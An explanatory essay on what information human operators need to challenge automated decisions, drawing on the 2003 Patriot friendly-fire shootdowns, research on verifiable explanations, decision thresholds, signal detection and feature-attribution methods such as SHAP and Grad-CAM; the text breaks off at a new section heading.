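# What Explanation a Human Operator Needs to Challenge an Automated Decision

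## The operator's position: approving, supervising and overriding

In many safety-critical systems, a computer makes decisions and a person, the operator, can approve, change or stop them while the system is running. Examples include driver-assistance systems, the control rooms of process plants and some air-defence batteries. To challenge a decision, the operator has to doubt it, check it and, if it is wrong, override it by replacing, changing or stopping it. The time window for a challenge runs from when the decision appears on a display to the last moment when an override still works, and may last minutes or only seconds.

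Engineers, psychologists and regulators all care about what the operator sees during that window. A good explanation helps the operator stop wrong decisions and let right ones through, while a poor one may only make the operator more confident or more nervous. Two military accidents from 2003 show how much can depend on what a display leaves out.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system whose computer tracks and classifies objects in the air. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters such as the battery's own.

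The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of the British inquiry, records what the crew saw. A symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery queried the track by IFF (Identification Friend or Foe, a radio exchange in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers with a code) and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

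The crew lacked other information too. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had no wide picture of the airspace. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, one of the two IFF modes in use in the theatre. The Tornado did not reply to the other, Mode 4, because its equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about.

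The computer had already used the missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the crew had almost nothing else to test the classification against, so their check repeated evidence behind the original decision. McCarthy, who reanalysed the accident in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that the battery relied on a single source of identification, which failed.

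Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a very low error rate could make many of the alerts false. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in thirty days, amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. It judged Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic protocol a poor match for a sky with 4,000 friendly flights to every enemy missile. If the computer had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alerts would have been wrong, although it was right about 99.99 per cent of the aircraft. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who led an Army study of the shootdowns, reports that two of the eleven actual engagements by US units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft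 and the other nine were against ballistic missiles (Hawley, 2007, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*).

### Gate or switch

In the case of the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, the operators misunderstood the state of their own system. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on the author's more than 35 years of work with Patriot, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, the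 first available launcher fired. The director either did not know which mode the system was in or forgot under pressure.

The two arrangements are usually called "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and they can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux call the first role a gate and the second a switch. They consider the two different in kind, although they are adjacent on a well-known scale of automation levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto.

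If the operator does nothing, whether from distraction, indecision or because there is still text to read, a decision that needs approval waits, but a decision that the operator can only override goes ahead. An operator on the loop therefore has to form a doubt and resolve it before time runs out, while an operator in the loop can hold a decision back just by staying unsure. Waiting is dangerous, though, if the missile is real. In the F/A-18 case, the standby order had added a makeshift approval step to an automatic system, and the ready order removed it. Before any explanation of the computer's reasoning, the director needed to know what the system would do by default and what the next command would trigger.

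Accounts of the Tornado shootdown are less clear about the crew's own position. The Ministry of Defence describes a crew that decided and launched, whereas Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The distinction may have made little practical difference, because Hawley considers an automated system with an inadequately trained crew to be in effect fully automated. Baum and Laux similarly argue that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging it, provides no real oversight. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself, which they argue reassures the public while hiding what the human can see or change.

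### The four steps of a challenge

A group at a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, one of a series of research meetings in computer science, considered whether a person in either position can do the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's working definition of human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. European Union law requires such oversight for high-risk AI.

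On this account, monitoring succeeds if the relevant cues are available and the overseer detects them and interprets them correctly. Intervention requires an overseer with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action. For an operator with a minute or less, these conditions amount to four steps: noticing a reason for doubt, checking the decision, finding a better action, and acting in time.

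To notice that a decision may be wrong, an operator needs a cue, such as two sensors that disagree or an input unlike anything in the system's tests. The cue has to stand out, because operators don't re-examine every decision of a system that is usually right. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such cue. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that operator training and procedures never incorporated this finding.

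Checking means finding out whether a particular decision is correct, which requires evidence that the decision does not already contain. Some researchers hold that an explanation helps only if it makes such a check possible. For the Patriot crew in the Tornado incident, a Mode 1 reply or the battalion's air picture could have provided that evidence. The Ministry of Defence inquiry thought a better view of the wider operation would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

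An operator who has found an error still needs a better option and has to know the drawbacks of each alternative. Here the better option was to wait. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is about to hit its radar will wait only if it knows how many seconds it can safely wait.

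Besides time, an operator who wants to stop an automated action needs a control that can stop it and enough information to know when to use it. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who did not do so in the F/A-18 case. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged the aircraft.

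### Following too readily, rejecting too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other available evidence. Hawley diagnosed it in the Patriot crews, whose organisation had taught them to fire early and to trust the system without question. The label only partly fits the Tornado case, because the crew had hardly any other evidence to neglect. Hawley also warns against blaming the operators for decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Training or a clearer layout may help operators who overlook what is on their screens, but vigilance cannot supply information that the screen lacks. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in a case study of pilots that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users.

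The opposite error is to override a correct decision. After the shootdowns, the Air Force came close to making this error policy when it barred Patriot units from engaging without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so the order in effect took Patriot out of action. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. Hawley also warns that operators who distrust the automation during a mass missile attack may supervise it so closely that it cannot keep up.

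An operator who becomes more suspicious of every automated decision will catch more wrong decisions but also override more correct ones. Suppose ten out of a hundred decisions are wrong, and the operator rejects half of the hundred at random. On average, the operator will catch five errors and override forty-five correct decisions. An explanation that only raises or lowers the operator's general trust trades one kind of error for the other. To be useful, an explanation has to make the operator reject a larger share of the wrong decisions than of the correct ones.

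Gaube and colleagues describe three aims for human oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person intervenes on errors and leaves sound decisions in place, well enough that human and machine together outperform either one alone.

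Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which human-AI combinations performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the humans and improved it otherwise. A plausible reason for the losses is that when the AI is more accurate, a person without extra evidence overrides more right decisions than wrong ones.

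### The skill that monitoring wears away

Handover, the most modest of the three aims, assumes a person who is ready to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about process plants but includes examples from the flight deck, explains why automation tends to leave operators unready. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Diagnostic knowledge also fades, because people retain it by using it and seeing the results. Operators also need time to build a running sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this. An operator who has to step in suddenly lacks that time and must act on minimal information.

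Operators' attention fails sooner than their skill. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A general at the Army's air-defence centre described Patriot duty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Patriot officers' skills had also weakened. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had let some of their skills in tracking friendly and enemy aircraft atrophy.

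Bainbridge argued that when a computer decides faster than a person, on more variables and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can judge only whether its decisions look "acceptable". She asked by what standard the operator could judge them if the designers had automated the task because human judgment was inadequate, and called the monitor's job "an impossible task". Where a person must monitor the details, she recommended that the computer use methods, criteria and a speed that the operator can follow, even if this makes it less technically efficient. She saw no place for a human check on failures that unfold within a few seconds. Those need a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she held that nobody should build the plant.

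Training can restore some of the lost skill. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes desktop exercises based on ambiguous situations that experts had described. Soldiers who used the exercises reported significant improvement in six of eleven skill areas, but these self-ratings do not establish whether anyone would stop a wrong engagement. The Army also changed its training after 2003, and Hawley reports that trainees now learn to query the system to confirm or disconfirm its classifications. Querying helps only if the system can provide the information needed to check a classification.

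### Explanation, justification and appeal

An explanation in the narrow sense describes how an output arose, while a justification gives reasons why the output is right by some standard. An explanation can be accurate even when the output is wrong. "Flight profile matches an anti-radiation missile, no IFF reply" would have been a true account of how Patriot's computer classified the Tornado, but the aircraft was friendly. The fault was in the classification criteria, which the British inquiry held should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A crew cannot redesign criteria in a minute, but knowing that the match was to a generic worldwide profile would have given this crew a reason to look again.

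Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, draw on the same distinction when they say that contesting a decision takes both a description of the "how" and a justification of the "why". They call AI systems contestable when they stay open and responsive to human intervention at every stage from design to use. Some of the features they collect from earlier research suit an operator well. One lets the operator correct or override a decision or, where a direct override is impossible, add context that the system lacked. Another is a second automated system that runs alongside the first, with the decision flagged for human review when the two disagree.

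Their main concern, though, is the people affected by decisions, such as someone disputing an automated refusal. That person usually appeals after the decision has taken effect and has time to assemble arguments for a human reviewer, who can reverse the outcome or order a remedy. An operator has to challenge a decision before it takes effect, or at least before its effect is final. There is no hearing, and rules of engagement, procedures or design limits normally fix the standard in advance. The operator has only seconds to check whether the case on the screen meets that standard.

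## When an explanation makes a decision checkable

An operator who doubts a decision has to check it before time runs out, and some explanations make the check quicker. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes checking easier. They wanted to explain confusing results from experiments in which an AI system recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. Explanations often made people more likely to follow the recommendation, whether or not it was right. They rarely produced complementary performance, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

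### The maze and the certificate

Fok and Weld's main example is an AI system that has to say whether any path leads from a maze's entrance to its exit. If it answers only "yes", a person can trust the answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the system also draws a path, the person can trace it, and a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer correct. The person then has to solve only the mazes in which the drawn path fails. Together, the person and the system can therefore do better than either alone, even when the system is less accurate than the person.

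Fok and Weld compare the drawn path to a certificate in computer science. For some yes-or-no problems, every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly even if finding it would take very long. These problems form the class NP, and the hardest of them are called NP-complete. One NP-complete problem is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. All known methods of finding such a colouring can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but a computer can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once.

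The comparison is loose, since a computer can solve an ordinary maze quickly. But a human operator has limited time, and a person can trace a given path through a maze much faster than they can find one.

A faulty certificate does not disprove the claim it was meant to support. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but if a path runs into a wall, another may still work. Checking a claim that the maze has no solution requires different evidence, such as an unbroken line of wall between entrance and exit. Similarly, an operator who finds a flaw in the reasons for an alarm has grounds to doubt it, but the alarm may still be right.

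### Degrees of checkability

Most explanations give some help but fall short of a full proof. Fok and Weld suggest that a drawing of 90 per cent of the path might still save enough work to be useful. They also imagine the harder task of finding which of three exits has the shortest route from the start. Drawing only the route to the recommended exit would not help much, because the person would still have to work out the other two. Drawing the shortest route to each exit would make the comparison easy. Fok and Weld did not test these conjectures, but if they are right, an operator checking a system's choice among several actions may need to see the rejected ones too.

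Highlighting the text behind a decision can be enough to check the answer in one task and nearly useless in another. Suppose a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the passage in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can check the answer at a glance. Now suppose the system classes a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. That praise may be what drove the classification, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, and the reader has to read the whole review to discover this.

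The film review pairs a wrong answer with a plausible reason, which Fok and Weld consider one of the two common ways explanations fail to expose errors. The other is a right answer with a bad reason, which may lead a person to reject the answer. Even someone who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch and saves no time. Some answers cannot be checked when the person has to decide. For example, no explanation can establish whether a prisoner will reoffend, because that depends partly on future events.

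On their account, then, an explanation need not be faithful to help with a single decision. A system might find a path by one method and justify it by another, and the path would still be valid. Conversely, a full list of a large model's weights would be faithful, but nobody could use it to check a decision in a minute.

The person must also be able to recognise a correct answer. Fok and Weld draw on the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos, who studied when one member of a group can convince the others of a solution. The group needs a shared system of concepts and enough information, the listeners need enough knowledge to recognise the solution, and the member who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. An operator without the training or time to follow a proof is like a listener who can't recognise the solution.

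### The studies behind the claim

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier studies to support their argument. In 21, the explanation did not let people verify the recommendation, and the team did not achieve complementary performance. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and the team achieved complementary performance. In the other three, the team achieved it without a checkable explanation, but so did people given only the recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing.

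The pattern fits the theory closely, but the evidence is weaker than that fit suggests. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations enabled verification, after the studies' results had been published. The five successes also came from mazes and question answering, which have definite answers, while many of the failures involved forecasts of crime, income or prices. The table therefore cannot separate the effect of a good explanation from that of an easily checked task. None of the results comes from a control room or a cockpit.

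### An objection from decision theory

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the claim that an explanation must be verifiable to be useful. They start from an ideal agent who knows all the relevant probabilities and always chooses the action with the best expected result. Let X be the data about a case, Ŷ the system's prediction and Z its explanation. A program computes Z from X and Ŷ, so Z cannot contain anything about the world that is not already in them. If R stands for the agent's expected score, then

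R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The ideal agent gains nothing from the explanation because it can already extract everything from the data. Anyone who expects the explanation to help people assumes that they cannot do this unaided. Guo and colleagues conclude that an explanation may help in ways other than proving the answer. For instance, a notice that the system is often unreliable gives no information about the answer in a particular case, but it could lead people to make better use of what they already know.

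The maze example still holds despite this argument. An ideal agent would see the path as soon as it saw the maze, but the drawing helps a human because it saves work. That can determine whether an operator with a minute to decide checks the decision at all. The objection does show that "only" is too strong. A warning that the system is working outside its operating limits, the conditions for which its designers built and tested it, can justify an override without showing whether this particular decision is wrong.

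Guo and colleagues also offer three measures of an explanation's value. The theoretic value is how much better the ideal agent does with the case data than with only the base rates. If it is small, no explanation can help much. The human-complementary value is how much better the ideal agent does with the data than with people's unaided decisions, which measures the information people leave unused. The behavioural value is how much the explanation changes real people's scores.

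They applied the measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already contained, and their effect on average accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heat maps of important words raised accuracy by ten points, but highlighting random words raised it by seven. Random highlights carry no information about the review, so most of the ten-point gain probably came from people becoming more willing to follow a system that was better at the task than they were.

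### Evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports a direct test in which people judged whether sentences written by an AI model were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It was right on 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, against 75.1 per cent for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only about 60 per cent of the time, and people did better.

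The researchers showed different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups and compared their scores on those 280 sentences. People who saw only the search results and quotations scored 79.3 per cent where the fact-checker was right, against 71.3 per cent for people without help. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0 per cent against 61.5, which was not a significant difference. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict scored higher still where the fact-checker was right, at 84 to 86 per cent, but significantly lower than people without help where it was wrong.

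When the AI handled the sentences it was confident about and people with quotations handled the rest, the combination reached 91.3 per cent. This is complementary performance, and it fits Fok and Weld's theory, since a reader can check a quotation against a claim. But the raters were slow, completing about fourteen sentences an hour. An aid that helps new operators may also become useless or harmful as they gain experience. In a later round, the unaided raters had improved with practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with its verdict and confidence score made people less accurate.

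Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a page of design guidance, adopts Fok and Weld's idea. It warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and that designers should test them with the system's actual users.

A more accurate AI model may give reasons that are less useful for checking its answers. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well the reasons that language models give for their answers let a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score weights right and wrong answers equally, so a reader who accepts every answer from a usually correct model gets 0.5, the same as guessing at random. Across seven models, all older than today's best, the more accurate ones tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch.

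Most of the ratings came from three language models, whose judgments the researchers had compared with those of 19 students. The students judged 83.6 per cent of mathematical answers correctly without the reasons and 80.9 per cent with them. Judgments did not consistently improve when the reasons were rewritten in a clearer style or when less certain language was used for answers in which the model had low confidence. Outside information helped modestly. For mathematics, the researchers compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and marked the disagreements. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and flagged the doubtful ones.

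### Checking by a fallible person

The theory of certificates assumes a checker who never makes mistakes, but *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models one who can. In its model, a person questions an AI system about one claim, accepts the claim once it passes enough checks, and rejects it if it fails a check or the allotted rounds run out. Each additional check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but also gives them another chance to reject a true one by mistake.

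One of their examples is a conference schedule that is supposed to have no conflicts. Suppose it has 100 requirements and one conflict may be hidden among them. An organiser who checks requirements at random has to check 95 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If one check in a hundred wrongly flags a conflict, a schedule with no conflicts will pass all 95 checks only about 38 per cent of the time.

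Other problems allow checks that are likely to fail if there is an error anywhere. To test whether one table of numbers is the product of two others, a person can multiply both sides by a randomly chosen column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time, so it passes five correctly done tests at most about 3 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, under assumed levels of mental effort, five of these small checks can be reliable enough when a full multiplication with the same effort is not. Their simulations included no human participants, so researchers still need to measure how reliably people carry out such checks. Designers can apply this by looking for a few checks that would each be likely to fail if the decision were wrong.

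### When an override is worth its cost

Operators usually have to act on evidence that falls short of proof. How strong it must be depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let M be the cost of accepting a wrong decision, F the cost of a needless override and p the probability that the decision is wrong. Assume for now that overriding a wrong decision puts it right. Leaving the decision alone then has an expected cost of pM, and overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Overriding is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is to say when

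p > F / (F + M).

If a missed error does five times as much harm as a needless override (M = 5, F = 1), the operator should override once the probability of error exceeds 1/6, or about 17 per cent, even if the decision is probably correct.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the system's decisions are wrong. Before the operator looks at any evidence, the odds of an error are 1 to 19. The threshold of 1/6 corresponds to odds of 1 to 5, so the operator needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 19/5, or 3.8. An explanation therefore has to reveal something at least 3.8 times as likely to appear when the decision is wrong as when it is right. A reason that sounds equally plausible in both cases does not change the odds. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to one half and the evidence has to be 19 times as likely to appear when the decision is wrong.

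The assumption that an override corrects the error matters a good deal. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images with a system that is right only 10 per cent of the time but whose explanations let both of them recognise every error. Avery, who is 80 per cent accurate alone, reaches 82 per cent with the system. Blake, who is 50 per cent accurate alone, reaches only 55 per cent, because Blake often replaces the system's errors with new ones. If an operator's overrides correct only half of the wrong decisions, the evidence in the example above has to be 7.6 times as likely under a wrong decision as under a correct one, instead of 3.8 times.

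The rule is to judge an override by what the operator could have known at the time. Fok and Weld similarly distinguish outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate only if the accepted answer turns out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person follows whichever is more likely to be right, the system or their own judgment. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard because grading by outcome would call for opposite responses to two identical loan applications if one borrower later repaid and the other did not.

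### Sensitivity and bias

With the same costs and error rate, 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. An operator who never overrides lets all 50 errors through, at a cost of 250. The table compares this operator with three others.

| Wrong decisions rejected | Right decisions rejected | Caught errors | Needless overrides | Total cost | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 250 | 95% |
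| 20% | 2% | 10 | 19 | 219 | 94.1% |
| 60% | 10% | 30 | 95 | 195 | 88.5% |
| 90% | 3% | 45 | 28.5 | 53.5 | 96.7% |

The operator who rejects 60 per cent of wrong decisions and 10 per cent of right ones does less harm than one who never intervenes, although fewer of the final decisions are right. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but here accepting a wrong decision does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Overriding reduces the total harm as long as the operator is more than 3.8 times as likely to reject a wrong decision as a right one, which is also the threshold for a single case.

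Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out signals from noise, separates two reasons why operators differ. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones. Bias is the general readiness to reject. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed analysing human oversight in these terms. With H for the share of wrong decisions that the operator rejects and A for the share of right ones, the standard formulas are

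d′ = Z(H) − Z(A) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(A)],

where Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, with one half at zero. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A higher c means more reluctance to reject.

The operator who rejects 20 per cent of wrong decisions and 2 per cent of correct ones has a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2 and a bias (c) of 1.4. For the operator with rates of 60 and 10 per cent, the values are 1.5 and 0.5, so this operator is slightly better at telling errors apart but mainly much readier to reject. For 90 and 3 per cent they are 3.2 and 0.3, and the big change is in sensitivity. On the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, the lowest costs these operators could reach by adjusting bias alone are about 214, 183 and 52, only slightly below their actual costs of 219, 195 and 53.5. In this example, telling operators to be more suspicious or more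 trusting would reduce the cost only slightly, and nearly all of the possible gain would come from helping them see which decisions are wrong.

Several recent experiments suggest that explanations often shift bias without improving sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present, with simulated AI help that was right 70 per cent of the time. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to say "present" than people without AI, and the shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed roughly as much evidence as those working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation. Knowledge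 of the task improved sensitivity but did not protect against the shift in bias.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. When people's first judgment differed from the AI's, they adopted its answer in 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and 20 per cent of those where it was wrong. Those pooled rates imply that people discriminated only weakly between right and wrong answers, with a d′ of about 0.4. Explanations brought no clear overall improvement in discrimination in 16 further experimental conditions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found in an experiment that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but cautions against reading the gain as evidence that people could tell correct advice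 from incorrect.

Berger and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require that ability. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. This was more accurate than giving the AI's advice to one person in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. But it did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time, while people who received the advice directly kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time. Where a missed error does far more harm than a needless override, higher overall accuracy may not make up for that loss. A second operator is also seldom available within seconds.

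### What only the operator knows

An operator can also have a good reason to override the system without checking its answer when they have information that the system lacks. For example, a plant operator may have heard that a maintenance crew has just disconnected a sensor. Economists call such knowledge private information. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) models a person who decides using both the algorithm's recommendation and private information that the algorithm does not have.

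To use such knowledge well, the operator has to know whether the system has already taken it into account. Suppose the costs and the 5 per cent chance of error are the same as before, and the operator learns a fact that is four times as likely when the decision is wrong as when it is right. If the system did not have this fact, and the fact is independent of the evidence the system used, the odds of an error rise from 1:19 to 4:19. The probability of an error is then 17.4 per cent, just above the threshold, so the operator should override the decision. If the 5 per cent already reflects the fact, the probability is still 5 per cent and the operator should leave the decision alone.

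Double counting can also make an operator too confident in the system. The Patriot crew's IFF check on the Tornado, for example, only repeated evidence the computer had already used.

To make a decision checkable, an explanation has to show which information the system used, how old it was and which expected inputs were missing. If an explanation had shown the Patriot crew that the classification already took the missing Mode 4 reply into account and that no Mode 1 check was possible, they could have seen that another unanswered query added no new information. A list of the most influential inputs is less useful here, because an input left off the list may have had little influence or may never have reached the system.

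*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) analyses systems that point a person to selected facts about a case instead of giving a recommendation. The person can verify these facts and combine them with private information. A sophisticated reader in this model also considers why the algorithm chose these facts and left out others, and draws conclusions from that. An operator under time pressure can hardly do this, so the display should mark missing inputs.

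Designers can test whether operators hold useful private information. Guo and colleagues suggest comparing how well an ideal agent would do with the system's inputs alone and with those inputs plus people's unaided decisions. If adding the decisions improves the result, people are using information the system lacks.

People who have such information may still weigh it badly. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarises research by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people often rely too much on an algorithm when their own insight is more valuable and too little when it is less valuable. It also cites a study by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms when they had to decide quickly.

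## Accounts of the model's reasoning: feature scores, heat maps and written reasons

Many systems give the operator an account of how the model reached its output instead of evidence that the output is right. The account may be a list of inputs with scores, an image with the influential areas coloured in, or a written reason. Most experiments that deliberately give professionals wrong advice come from medicine, where researchers can use past or simulated patients without hurting anyone.

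### Scoring the inputs

A feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. Suppose a model uses blood pressure, age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, to rate from 0 to 100 how urgently an intensive-care patient needs a drug that raises blood pressure. An average patient is rated 20 and one particular patient is rated 80, so the scores have to account for the 60-point difference. To calculate them, software runs the model on mixtures of that patient's values and average ones.

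| Values taken from this patient (the rest are average) | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Blood pressure | 40 |
| Lactate | 30 |
| Age | 25 |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 75 |
| Blood pressure and age | 45 |
| Lactate and age | 35 |
| All three | 80 |

The simplest method, occlusion, replaces one input at a time with its average value and records how far the rating falls. Replacing this patient's blood pressure lowers the rating from 80 to 35, so blood pressure scores 45. Lactate scores 35 and age 5. These scores add up to 85, more than the 60 points to be explained, because low blood pressure and high lactate reinforce each other. Separately they raise the rating by 20 and 10 points, but together they raise it by 55, and both scores include the extra 25 points.

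A widely used method called SHAP avoids the double counting. It borrows a rule from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Starting from the average patient, the software puts in the real values one by one and notes how much each changes the rating. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the score of input i, n is the number of inputs, v is the model's rating, and S is the set of inputs added before i. The sum runs over all n! orders. Blood pressure adds 20 points when it comes before lactate and 45 when it comes after, so its average is 32.5. Lactate scores 22.5 and age 5, so the three scores total 60. Three inputs require eight ratings, but thirty would require more than a billion, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of orders or uses shortcuts that work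 for a particular kind of model.

A nurse can use the scores to decide which reading to check first. If a second measurement shows that the blood-pressure sensor has slipped, the rating was based on a wrong reading. But the nurse cannot find the corrected rating by subtracting the SHAP score for blood pressure, 32.5, from the rating of 80. That gives 47.5, whereas the model's rating with average blood pressure is 35. An operator who doubts a sensor therefore needs the model to be run again with a different value.

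A sensor error is harder to detect when the sensor wrongly shows an average value. The reading gets a SHAP score of zero because it matches the average patient's, so the list of high-scoring inputs omits the one that caused the model's error.

The scores also don't establish whether the model's rule is sound. Lactate gets a high score whether the model overreacts to it or responds correctly to a very ill patient. A 2025 checklist for evaluating medical AI, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, warns that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap. When they do, an operator can learn little from the list of contributors about whether a particular prediction is wrong.

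### Colouring the image

Single pixels in an image mean little, so a heat map colours whole regions by their influence on the output. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) used Grad-CAM, a common heat-map technique, on a model that reads chest X-rays. Their network reduces each X-ray to a seven-by-seven grid and computes 1,024 numbers for each cell. Each number measures how strongly a visual pattern learned in training appears in that cell.

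To explain a finding of pneumonia, Grad-CAM calculates how much the pneumonia score would rise or fall if a pattern were slightly stronger in a given cell of the grid. The average across all the cells is the pattern's weight. For each cell, the software then multiplies each pattern's strength by its weight and adds up the results. If there were only two patterns, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with strengths of 3 and 1 would get 1.3. A cell with strengths of 0 and 4 would get −0.8, which the method sets to zero. Finally, the software stretches the 49 totals over the X-ray and colours the highest ones most strongly.

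A doctor can quickly see whether the colour lies over the lungs or over something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of the film. The map doesn't show how the model used the coloured area. Infection and excess fluid can both cloud the lower lung, and a map for either diagnosis might look the same. A grid of 49 cells is also too coarse to show small details.

### Writing a reason

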